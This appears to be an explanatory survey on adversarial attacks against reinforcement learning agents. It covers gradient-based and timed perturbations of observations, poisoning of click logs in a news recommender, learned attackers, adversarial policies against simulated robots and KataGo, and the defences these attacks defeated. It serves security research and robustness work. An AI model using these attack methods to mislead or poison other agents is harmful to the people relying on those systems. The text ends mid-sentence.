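# Adversarial attacks on AI agents that act and learn through interaction

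## What does it mean to attack an agent that learns by interacting?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a score for what followed, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. Such agents have beaten champions at Go, and engineers have trained others to steer cars and to pick the stories on a news site. Companies use related methods to train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers.

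In an adversarial attack on an agent, an attacker deliberately manipulates something the agent takes in to make the agent perform badly or do what the attacker wants. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) traces much of the field's method to older attacks on classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as images into categories, but adds that those attacks do not carry over straightforwardly to agents.

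### A news recommender as an agent

A news site can use software to choose which article each visitor sees at the top of its front page. When a visitor arrives, the software has a list of numbers describing that visitor (such as location and past reading) and the articles on offer. It displays one article and records a 1 if the visitor clicks or a 0 if not. It then revises its estimate of which articles suit which visitors and repeats the process for the next visitor. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) described this loop and tested an algorithm for it on a log of over 33 million events from Yahoo's front page. The algorithm drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard method that ignored the differences between visitors. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) later reported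 a similar system running live on the portal MSN and learning continuously from clicks.

The description of the visitor and the articles is called the observation. Displaying an article is the action, and the 1 or 0 is the reward, which the agent is trained to maximize. The policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. In larger systems, it is usually a neural network.

For most agents the next reward is too little to go by, because an action can pay off, or do damage, much later. The return adds up the rewards from the present step onwards, usually giving later ones less weight:

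$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps ahead adds 0.81 to the return. The action value, written Q(s, a), is the average return if the agent takes action a in situation s and follows its policy from then on.

A Markov decision process describes this interaction mathematically. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. An agent usually has only observations of the state, which come from sensors or software and may be incomplete or wrong. An attacker can exploit the difference between these observations and the true state.

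Li and colleagues model the recommender as a contextual bandit, a simplified case of learning by interaction. The article it shows doesn't affect who visits next, so to maximise its return, it only has to make each visitor as likely as possible to click. A car is different because turning the wheel changes what the camera records afterwards.

### From a misread picture to a misled agent

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has chosen to make a model err. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted the input values of a photograph by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014). People cannot see the change, but it made the classifier GoogLeNet switch its label from "panda" to "gibbon", as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts.

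The attack works because of the direction of the change. For every input value, the attacker computes whether raising or lowering it increases the model's error, then moves it by the same tiny amount as the others in the direction that does. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n inputs, the weights have average size m and the step is ε, the total moves by εmn. For example, with 100,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and a step of 0.007, the total shifts by 7. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger step, 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, at which people can still read the digits. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

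An agent, unlike a classifier, has to continue from the situation its mistake creates. A car that misreads one camera frame and drifts towards the kerb must choose its next action from a worse position, even if every later frame is clean. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the damage may take several steps to appear, which makes attacks harder to design and their effects harder to measure. They also note that attacks which push an agent into a poor action at each step may have little effect on its total reward. Counting wrong actions is therefore an unreliable way to measure harm.

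An attacker can also wait for critical decision points, which a classifier that handles unrelated pictures doesn't have. Lin and colleagues found that small perturbations at these points could lead an agent to take a poor course of action, and *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) concludes from their work that a perturbation's timing matters as much as its size.

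An agent's actions also affect what data it receives next. The news site learns whether a visitor would click on an article only if it displays that article. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a system that never tries alternatives will reinforce its own biased decisions, and that fast clicks on "clickbait" can temporarily skew a recommender even without an attacker. An attacker could exploit the same mechanism. If a few false signals lower the estimate for an article enough, the software stops displaying it and never receives the honest clicks that would have corrected the estimate.

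### Frozen agents and learning agents

An attack can leave a lasting change in an agent only if the agent is still learning. A frozen agent's weights (the numbers inside its network) and stored memory no longer change, so an attacker can mislead it only through its current inputs. Once those inputs are clean again, the agent responds as it did before, although any harm already done, such as a car crash, remains. A learning agent keeps changing its weights, memory or skills as it is used. Skills are written procedures that the agent draws from past tasks and reuses in later ones. An attacker can also poison a learning agent, which means corrupting what it learns from so that it later behaves differently on clean inputs, even after the attacker is gone.

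One product can be both on the same day. Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, describe a news site that collects clicks through the day and updates its policy at night. Between updates the policy stays fixed. Someone who feeds the site a false visitor profile at noon gets a different article for that one visit. Someone who breaks into the log that evening and alters the recorded clicks changes what other people see tomorrow. (The noon visit goes into the log as well, so even that trick can become a small dose of poison.)

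*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates poisoning during training from evasion, the use of adversarial examples during deployment. That division suits a classifier that a company trains once and then releases. A system that trains on its interactions with users collects its training data during deployment, so it is more useful to ask what effects of an attack remain once the attacker has stopped and the inputs are clean.

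Some agents fall between those that keep learning and those that are fixed after training. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) examines false rewards given at test time to an agent that adapts by consulting a record of its recent experience. The agent's weights don't change, so the harm should last only as long as the false entries remain in the record.

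### The ways in

An attacker can target almost any part of the loop between the agent and its environment. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a worst-case attacker that can act on any component of the Markov decision process, from what the agent observes to how one state follows another. In practice, who can reach each component varies a good deal.

| Channel | Example | Who could plausibly control it | What persists after the attack ends |
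|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | A sticker on a road sign; a false visitor profile | Anyone who can alter the scene, the sensor or the data feed | Frozen agent: only the consequences of its actions. Learning agent: also whatever it learned from the false inputs |
| Other players | An opponent who steers the game into positions the victim handles badly | Any participant in the same game, market or stretch of road | Frozen agent: only the consequences of its actions. Learning agent: also habits formed against that opponent |
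| Reward or rating | False clicks or ratings; an edited log | Users who click or rate; insiders and intruders with access to the log | Frozen agent: nothing, if its policy no longer uses rewards. Learning agent: a changed policy, until honest data or retraining outweigh the false signals |
| Training environment | A simulator with altered rules; training data with a planted trigger | Whoever supplies the simulator or data, or does the training | The altered policy, even after the agent is frozen |
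| Memory and skills | A false note or faulty procedure that the agent saves | Users, authors of documents the agent reads, anyone who can write to a shared store | The entry, until someone removes it; the weights may be untouched |

The trigger in the fourth row activates a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present. The second row covers attackers who influence the victim only by interacting with it, without tampering with anything. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one such method. Researchers use the term "adversarial policy" for a policy that an attacker trains to do this against one particular victim.

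The literature also describes other kinds of attack. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists action poisoning, in which the attacker alters the agent's action before it takes effect, and *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions attacks that directly change the policy network's parameters. Both usually require the attacker to already have some access inside the system, so the problem looks much like an ordinary computer break-in.

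### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker can reach, how much they may change, what they want, and how stealthy they need to be.

An attacker's access includes both what they know about the system and what they can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim's weights and internal values, and in a black-box attack they do not. Definitions of "black-box" vary. Demontis and colleagues reserve the term for an attacker who knows nothing about the system, while Vassilev and colleagues also apply it to one who can send queries and read the answers. An attacker without the weights can sometimes train a stand-in model, build the attack against that, and use it on the real target. Demontis and colleagues consider the white-box setting often unrealistic but defend it as a worst-case test, which is a fair way to read most white-box results. Knowledge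 alone may be of little use, since someone with a complete copy of a model's weights may have no way to change its rewards.

The budget limits how much the attacker can change. In the panda example, it was 0.007 per input value. The study of in-context agents limits the share of time steps at which the agent receives a false reward, and Ma and colleagues measure the attack by the number of click records altered.

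Some attackers want to lower the agent's return in any way they can. Others want the agent to behave in a specific way, such as showing one article to one group of readers, which might barely change total clicks. Attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker reaches the stated goal, therefore measures different things in different studies.

Stealth may mean that the perturbation is too small to see. It may also mean that the attack has few side effects, since an operator who never inspects the log could still notice that the front page looks unusual.

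Ma and colleagues' experiment on real Yahoo click logs from May 2009 shows how much these details matter. Their hypothetical attacker knows the learning algorithm, can read the whole log and can change the clicks in it. The attacker wants the recommender to show one type of visitor the article it ranks lowest of 20 for that type. They tried this for a common, a moderately common and a rare visitor type. They altered a log of 8,000 visits, then tested the resulting policy on later visits.

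| Target visitor type | Appearances in the test data | Click records altered, of 8,000 | Test visits on which the chosen article changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent | 5,508 | 82 | 54% |
| Middle | 106 | 9 | 7.5% |
| Least frequent | 1 | 19 | 50% |

The attack succeeded in all three cases. In the last, the targeted visitor type appeared only once, but the recommendation changed on half of all visits. Ma and colleagues consider side effects on that scale easy to detect, and those in the middle case much harder. Only the middle case would satisfy an attacker who wanted to show one article to a small group unnoticed, though the first and last would be far more useful to an attacker who wanted to disrupt the whole page.

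The size of the attack also depends on whether it is measured against visits or clicks. The 82 altered records were 1% of the visits, but they added about a third as many clicks as the site had really received. Each one turned a non-click on the target article into a click, and the effort ratios that Ma and colleagues report imply only about 250 genuine clicks in the whole log. In the middle case, the addition was under 4%.

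The biggest difference between the imagined attacker and an ordinary user is access to the log. Someone with only a web browser cannot edit the log or use the full set of records to work out which few to change, as the attacker did. They could click on the target article, but only when the site displays it, and a policy that ranks the article last will seldom do so. Ma and colleagues leave the case of attackers who add new data points to future work. Their test also holds the poisoned policy fixed, so it does not measure how many nights of honest clicks would undo the damage.

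## How can small changes to what an agent observes make it act badly?

A policy network computes an action from an observation much as a classifier computes a label from a picture, so the method that made a classifier mislabel a panda as a gibbon also works on agents. Huang, Papernot and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017). Later papers trace this line of research to theirs, though two other groups published similar attacks the same year.

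Their set-up became the standard one. The victim's policy is frozen, and the attacker may slightly change each observation before the policy receives it, but not the world itself. In Pong, for example, the attack alters the image the agent receives without moving the ball.

### The fast gradient sign attack on a policy

A picture of a panda has a true label, but a frame from a game has none, so Huang and colleagues assume that the trained policy plays well and treat its own favourite action, a*, as the right answer. If π(a*|x) is the probability that the policy gives this action on seeing input x, the loss is

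$$J(x) = -\log \pi(a^*|x)$$

The loss is close to 0 when the policy is nearly certain of a*, and it grows as that probability falls. For a small change η to the input, the loss is approximately

$$J(x+\eta) \approx J(x) + \sum_i g_i \eta_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i}$$

As in the panda attack, each input value moves by the full limit ε in the direction that raises the loss, which is the sign of its g:

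$$\eta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method. It takes little compute because a single backward pass through the network gives every g. It makes the favourite action less likely, but the attacker can't choose what the agent does instead.

Gradient-based attacks need an extra step against a deep Q-network (DQN), a common type of agent. A DQN estimates the action value Q(s, a) of every action and takes the action with the highest value. A tiny change to one pixel usually doesn't change which action that is, so the gradient of the choice is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore convert the Q-values into probabilities, but only to compute the attack. During play, the agent still takes the action with the highest value.

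The limit on size can take other forms. The agents in these experiments receive the last four frames of the game, each 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 values. With ε at 0.001, one limit lets the attacker change every value by 0.001. Another lets the attacker concentrate the same total change, about 28, in a few pixels, turning about 28 values from black to white. In one Pong frame, the best attack under the second limit drew a fake ball below the real one.

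Huang and colleagues tested both kinds of budget, and one in between, on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained agents with DQN and with two algorithms, TRPO and A3C, whose networks output action probabilities directly. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights, kept up to three of the best, and averaged the scores over ten games. In many cases, a change of 0.001 per value cut the agent's score by half or more. DQN agents' scores tended to fall the most, and for the same total budget, large changes to a few pixels lowered scores more than the other kinds of change.

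An ordinary 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, so saving one of these attacked frames in that format would erase the change of 0.001. The panda's change of 0.007 was one full step, because that network's inputs were scaled differently.

The attack also worked, though less well, when the attacker did not have the victim's weights. Huang and colleagues computed perturbations against one agent and fed them to another that had learned the same game. The damage was smaller when the two agents differed only in their random starting weights, and smaller still when they were trained with different algorithms. Even then, the victim's score fell significantly in most games, especially at larger values of ε. Changes to a few pixels remained almost as effective on the second agent, perhaps because any network that has learned Pong responds to a fake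 ball as it would to a real one. The attacker still needs a copy of the environment to train in, which is easy to get for an Atari game but much harder for a company's private simulator.

An agent that copes with random noise can still fail when an attacker chooses the disturbance. *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared the gradient attack with random noise on an A3C agent playing Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel made little difference, and it took about 0.05 to ruin the agent's play. The paper reports that the gradient attack succeeded at levels lower by an order of magnitude or more.

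### Choosing the moment

Most frames in a game of Pong don't matter. While the ball is on the far side of the screen, the agent can move its paddle the wrong way and lose nothing. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the victim's own policy to find the frames that do matter. At every step they subtract the probability of the least likely action from that of the most likely one:

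$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a|s) - \min_a \pi(a|s)$$

When the difference c(s) is small, the agent has no strong preference between actions, so a wrong move is probably harmless. The attacker therefore attacks only when c(s) passes a threshold, and pushes the policy towards the action it had ranked last. Across five Atari games, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the score, on average, as much as attacking all of them.

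Kos and Song attacked when the agent's estimate of the reward it was about to collect was high, altering about 120 frames per game. Altering every tenth frame instead changed about 125 frames per game and did much less harm. Because the two attacks altered nearly the same number of frames, the comparison isolates the effect of timing well, though it comes from one game and one training algorithm.

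Lin and colleagues also tried to steer an agent to a state of the attacker's choosing, which they call an enchanting attack. The attacker first trains a model to predict future frames from a sequence of actions. The attacker then samples 2,000 possible sequences, keeps the 400 that end closest to the target, and samples again around those to choose a plan. The attacker perturbs what the agent observes to make it take the plan's first action, then plans again from wherever the agent ends up. For targets up to 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the model predicted frames less accurately. The targets were states that a random series of moves could reach, so the experiment shows that an attacker can steer these agents, but it didn't test steering them into a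 disaster.

### Perturbations computed in advance

An attacker who alters a live video feed has little time to change each frame. Atari games, for example, run at 60 frames a second, which leaves about 17 milliseconds. Slower attacks, such as those that solve an optimisation problem at every step, can miss that deadline.

The gradient sign attack is fast enough, at one or two milliseconds, but Tekgul and Marchal (2021) point out in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* that it also requires changing frames the agent has already stored. The agent acts on four frames at once, and the attacker must see all four before computing a perturbation for the set. By then the earlier frames are in the agent's memory, and an attacker who could change them there would not need adversarial examples.

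One attack uses a single perturbation that works on almost any frame. The attacker records one game, copies the victim's network, and keeps the recorded states in which the choice of action matters most. The attacker then adjusts the perturbation until adding it changes the chosen action in 95% of those states. For a DQN agent playing Pong, this preparation took about 36 seconds, and adding the finished perturbation to a frame took 0.027 milliseconds.

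Tekgul and Marchal tested the method on three games and three training algorithms. With each pixel changed by at most 0.01, the agents' performance collapsed in every combination except Freeway with the PPO algorithm. The Pong agent went from winning every point, a score of 21, to losing every point. Kos and Song had already found that computing a new perturbation only every tenth frame and reusing it in between worked as well as computing one for every frame. With Tekgul and Marchal's method, the attacker still needs the victim's weights to prepare the attack, but needs much less access while carrying it out.

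### An attacker who plans ahead

In all of these attacks except the enchanting one, the attacker picks each perturbation without working out where it will lead. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines what the worst possible attacker would do. Its state-adversarial Markov decision process adds to the ordinary kind a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may show the agent in place of each state s, usually all those in which every value is within ε of the true one. The attacker picks an observation ŝ from this set and the agent chooses its action based on ŝ, but the next state depends on that action and the true state s.

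If the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment, like gravity in a physics simulator. The attacker's "action" is the choice of ŝ, and their reward is the victim's reward with its sign reversed. The probability that state s′ comes next is

$$\hat{p}(s'|s,\hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s})\, p(s'|s,a)$$

This depends only on the current state and the attacker's current choice, and the attacker's average reward for a given transition does too. The attacker therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and any algorithm that trains agents can also train attackers. The victim's return under the worst attacker satisfies

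$$V(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

The gradient sign attack does not account for the last term, γV(s′), the discounted value of the victim's next state. The argument also requires the victim's policy to stay fixed, because a policy that keeps learning would change the attacker's environment during the attack.

A small example shows how much that term can matter. Suppose a first perturbation can send the victim to state X or state Y. At X, the victim collects 0 now and 8 later. At Y, it collects 2 now, and a second perturbation then makes it lose 10.

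| First perturbation leads to | Reward now | Reward later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Y | 2 | −10 | −8 |

An attacker who minimises the victim's immediate reward picks X, because 0 is less than 2, and leaves the victim with a total of 8. An attacker who plans ahead picks Y, which gives the victim 2 at first but leaves it with a total of −8. The table doesn't discount later rewards, but with a discount factor γ, X would be worth 8γ and Y would be worth 2 − 10γ, so an attacker who plans would still pick Y for any γ above 1/9.

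An attacker can't reliably solve this by looking up the victim's own Q-values, because those values estimate the future reward the victim would earn if nobody interfered again. If an undisturbed victim would go on to earn more than 6 at Y, its Q-values would be higher for Y than for X, and an attacker who relied on them would choose X.

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) describes a small grid world in which the route to the goal and the route to the trap share a step. An attacker who always pushes the agent away from its preferred action stops it from taking the shared step, and so keeps it out of the trap. The paper proposes training a separate policy to minimise reward, then perturbing the agent's observations until the agent imitates that policy.

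Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, put the planning attacker into practice by training a network to output a perturbation at each step and rewarding it for every point the victim lost. The attacker doesn't use the victim's weights or gradients, but it has to interact with the victim many times to learn. They tested it on robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In the Ant task, a robot receives 111 numbers describing its body and earns reward by moving forward. An ordinary PPO agent scored 5,687 without an attack and 268 under the strongest earlier attack, which more or less stopped the robot from moving. The learned attacker lowered the score to −872 by making the robot move in the wrong direction.

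The same paper shows that this vulnerability does not come only from neural networks. In a small grid world, the agent followed the best policy, computed exactly with a table instead of a network. An attacker who could shift the agent's apparent position by one cell still repeatedly sent it into a trap.

A learned attacker struggles when observations are images, because each of its actions is then a whole image. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) splits the work in two. A learning component, the "director", decides which way to push the victim's action probabilities, and a gradient method then finds the pixel changes that push them that way. The director therefore chooses among a handful of actions instead of thousands of pixel values. On a DQN agent playing Pong, with changes limited to only 0.0002 per pixel, the two-part attacker brought the score down to −21,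 while the purely learned attacker left it at 20 out of 21 after the same amount of training. The two-part attacker needs the victim's weights, and on HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, it did less damage than the purely learned attacker.

### Defences, and the attacks that tested them

The obvious defence is to train the agent on attacked observations. Kos and Song found that this helped their Pong agent against gradient sign attacks, including some larger than those it had trained on. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues got much worse results on harder tasks. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, a PPO agent that trained under attack for half of its steps scored 174 with no attacker, compared with 3,168 for an ordinary agent. Their DQN agent for Pong, trained in a similar way, still lost every point under projected gradient descent, a stronger version of the gradient attack that takes several small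 steps while staying within the limit.

Their alternative was a **smoothness penalty**. At each state the agent visits in training, the algorithm looks for the permitted observation that would change the agent's action most, and penalises the size of that change. This is justified by a theorem showing that the worst attacker can reduce the return by at most a constant α times the largest possible change in the action probabilities. In practice this guarantee is weak. With a discount factor of 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest single reward, while no two returns can differ by more than 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore useful only if an attacker can change the probabilities by no more than about 1%.

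The penalty worked far better in experiments than one would expect from the bound. Zhang and colleagues tested it with five attacks, including two strong ones of their own. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, the best attack cut an ordinary PPO agent's score from 5,271 to 884, but the score of an agent trained with the penalty fell only from 6,624 to 6,074. A Pong agent trained with the penalty kept its perfect score of 21 when projected gradient descent was used to change each pixel by up to 1/255.

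Training against a **learned attacker** came next. Zhang and colleagues (2021) alternate between updating the attacker against the current agent and updating the agent against the current attacker. They also give the agent a memory of past observations. The attacker solves an ordinary Markov decision process when the agent is fixed, but an agent facing a fixed attacker has a harder problem because it must act without knowing the true state, and a single observation may not be enough for that. In the grid world, a controller with a small memory almost cancelled the attack. If the attacker can also adapt, there may be no policy without memory that is best in every state. On Ant, with memory and alternating training, the agent scored 716 under the worst of six kinds of attack, and adding the smoothness penalty raised this to 3,765.

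Sun and colleagues then attacked both kinds of defended agent. They also trained a new agent with the same alternating scheme, using their own attacker. The agents' scores on Ant are below, with the attacks in order of publication from left to right. Each score is an average over 50 runs with the same limit on the perturbation.

| Agent | No attack | Strongest attack of 2020 | Learned attacker | Two-part attacker |
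|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Smoothness penalty | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Trained against the learned attacker, with memory and penalty | 5,359 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Trained against the two-part attacker | 5,469 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

In 2020, the agent with the smoothness penalty appeared to keep about 80% of its score under attack. By mid-2021, attacks with perturbations of the same size had driven the same agent's score below zero. The agent in the third row also lost nearly all of its score. Both attacks required access to the victim's weights, so the learned attacker's column better indicates what an attacker without that access could do.

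The last row is less reassuring than it looks, because that agent was trained against the attack in the last column. On Hopper, an agent trained the same way scored 2,521 against the two-part attacker but only 1,529 against the older learned one. A score under attack only shows how the agent does against attacks that somebody has tried, and an average over several attacks, which Sun and colleagues also report, hides how the agent does against the worst one.

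**Denoising** cleans the policy's inputs without changing the policy. A defence called Visual Foresight predicts the current frame from earlier frames and actions, and uses the prediction in place of the real frame if the two would lead to suspiciously different actions. Tekgul and Marchal tested it on Pong with perturbations limited to 0.01. It restored the full score of 21 against the gradient sign attack, but the agent scored only about 0 against their own precomputed patterns and lost nearly every point against two other precomputed or reused perturbations. The defence probably did worse on these because a pattern present in every frame also contaminates the earlier frames it uses for prediction.

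In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) train one network to detect abnormal sequences of observations and another to reconstruct the true ones. The second network is used only when the first detects an abnormality, so the agent otherwise behaves as usual. They create the attacked observations for training from recordings, so that a physical robot doesn't fall over while it learns. Against four known kinds of attack on simulated robots, the defence worked about as well as training against a learned attacker. An attacker who designs perturbations to get past the detector would be harder to stop, and Tekgul and Marchal note that detectors for image classifiers have failed against such attackers.

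Rounding the inputs, or **quantising** them, is a simpler way to clean them. Converting frames to 8-bit values removes the change of 0.001 that halved many scores in Huang and colleagues' experiments. It wouldn't remove the precomputed patterns at 0.01, which span more than two 8-bit steps. Coarser rounding would throw away detail that the agent may need.

**Certificates** guarantee that no attack within a set limit, including new ones, can change an agent's chosen action. Instead of testing particular perturbations, the defender computes bounds on the network's outputs that hold for every permitted observation. The action is certified if these bounds show that it always scores highest. Zhang and colleagues in 2020 report the share of an agent's actions that they could certify. An agent can resist attacks even when this share is low, because the computed bounds can be much wider than the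 changes an attacker can really cause. One of their Pong agents kept a perfect score under attack although they could certify none of its actions.

A certificate also covers only the size of perturbation it was computed for, and the same is largely true of the other defences. Tekgul and Marchal tested five attacks on a Pong agent trained with the smoothness penalty. The agent won every point against all five when the perturbation limit was 0.01, but lost most or all of them when the limit was raised to 0.02.

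### Who could alter every frame?

Many of these attacks would be hard to carry out because the perturbations are so small. The 0.0002 perturbation that defeated the Pong agent is about a twentieth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, so no sticker, projector or ordinary camera could deliver it. The attacker would have to change the numbers inside the agent's software after the image has been captured and rescaled, and an attacker with that access could usually replace the agent's action directly.

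Tekgul and Marchal's attacker is more realistic, able to add a pattern to incoming frames but not to access the agent's memory or pause the environment. This could be someone who has compromised a camera or its link to a remote computer, though they would still need a copy of the victim's network to prepare the pattern. The attacker could also send blank or random frames, so a subtle pattern is mainly useful for avoiding detection when a person or program is watching the feed.

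An attacker can change the scene without access to the system. Huang and colleagues suggest that paint on a road could confuse a car's lane-following policy, and Lin and colleagues suggest something similar for a traffic sign, but neither group tested the idea. Painted marks appear in many frames without further effort, but they cover only part of each frame, have to work from changing distances and angles, and are visible to everyone. The experiments in this section used Atari games, small grid worlds and simulated robots, where the attacker could set each input value exactly.

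Zhang and colleagues offer another reason to study the worst case, which is that sensors also make errors. A robot that withstands the worst error within a certain range will withstand any other error in that range. This is a good reason to build defences, but it is little guide to how often an undefended agent would fail, because sensor errors would hardly ever combine by chance to do as much harm as the worst attack. On Ant, random noise within the same limit as the attacks reduced the undefended agent's score from 5,687 to 5,261, while the worst attack reduced it to −2,580.

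## Can an opponent's ordinary moves work as an adversarial example?

Most people who interact with an agent can't directly change its input data. A pedestrian can step in front of a car's camera but can't add noise to chosen pixels, and a trader can send orders that appear in a rival program's market data but can't alter anyone else's orders. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) give these examples in *Adversarial Policies* and ask whether an attacker can make a victim fail just by acting in a shared environment. The victim's observations would all be accurate, so the attacker would have to find behaviour that the victim handles badly.

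### Turning a two-player game into a one-player problem

The attacker controls one player in a game, and the victim is the other player. The attacker can play as many games as they like and watch what the victim does, but cannot see its weights. Those weights stay fixed throughout the attack, which Gleave and colleagues consider realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop changing it.

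Like the attackers who learned to alter observations, this one can treat a frozen victim as part of the environment, so the two-player game becomes a one-player problem. The difference is that the attacker's actions are now legal moves in the game. The attacker doesn't know how likely the victim is to make each reply, but doesn't need to. They can play games against the victim and train a policy by reinforcement learning on the results. (If the victim remembers earlier moves, as most of the robots below do, the full state includes that memory. The attacker can't see it, which makes learning harder.)

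### Robots that win by falling over

Gleave and colleagues attacked robots that Bansal and colleagues had trained in the MuJoCo simulator. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out, and in Sumo each robot tries to stay standing until the other has fallen. Each robot receives measurements of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. The robots had trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps by self-play, playing against copies or earlier versions of the agents in training.

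Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries against each victim and kept the best. The adversaries trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victims. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. They received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of games, while a normal blocker won 47%. It also stayed on the ground in Kick and Defend, and did better than normal opponents against most victims. In Sumo it would have lost by falling, so it knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two others, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did.

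To find out whether the adversary was winning through what the victim saw, Gleave and colleagues blinded the victim. They replaced the opponent's joint positions in its input with fixed values from a typical start of a game, and left everything else alone. In You Shall Not Pass the results were:

| Runner | Games won by a normal blocker | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
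| Cannot see its opponent | 78% | 1% at most |

When the runner could not see the adversary's position, it played worse in the ordinary game, but the adversary could almost never beat it. Hiding the position would not have helped the runner if the adversary had been winning by getting in the way. The adversary's posture therefore worked as an adversarial example, even though the joint positions the runner observed were accurate.

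Gleave and colleagues also tested opponents that moved at random or not at all. These won less than 1% of games in Sumo and You Shall Not Pass, so strange behavior alone was not enough to beat the robots in those games. In Kick and Defend they won 30% to 50%, so some of the adversary's success there may reflect weak victims.

The researchers also recorded 128 internal values from each victim's network at every step against a normal opponent and fitted a statistical model to them. They then used the model to estimate how likely the values recorded against other opponents were. Values recorded against the adversary were the least likely, but those recorded against a random opponent were only slightly more likely. Since random opponents seldom won, unusual activity inside the network can't fully explain the adversary's wins.

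Attacks in Sumo were much less effective against four-legged "Ant" robots than against humanoids. Gleave and colleagues think the number of the victim's inputs the attacker controls may matter, since an Ant's joint positions take 15 numbers and a humanoid's take 24. A four-legged robot is also harder to topple, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

Retraining the runner against its adversary cut the adversary's win rate to around 10%. A runner that trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against normal blockers. One that trained against both did better, though a normal blocker still beat it in 57% of games, compared with a little under half before. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the original had, but by lying down and tripping the runner, a more ordinary way to stop an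 opponent. The retraining may have removed the confusion the original adversary caused while leaving the runner easy to beat by other means.

### Attacking a superhuman Go program

These robots were well below human ability, so a stronger agent might not have such weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

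In Go, two players, one with black stones and the other with white, take turns placing a stone on a 19-by-19 grid of points or passing. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group. A player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search then looks ahead, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, and that with more than 128 visits it plays better than any human.

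Their attacker may enter any position into KataGo's network and read the output, but may not use the weights. They call this grey-box access. They chose this restriction even though anyone can download the weights.

The attacker also searches, but an ordinary search would be of little use. KataGo's search assumes that the opponent evaluates positions as it does itself, and an opponent who saw the trap would avoid it. Wang and colleagues' search uses the victim's own network to predict the replies. When it is the victim's turn in an imagined line of play, the search draws a move from the probabilities that the victim's network gives. On the attacker's own turns it explores the move c with the highest value of

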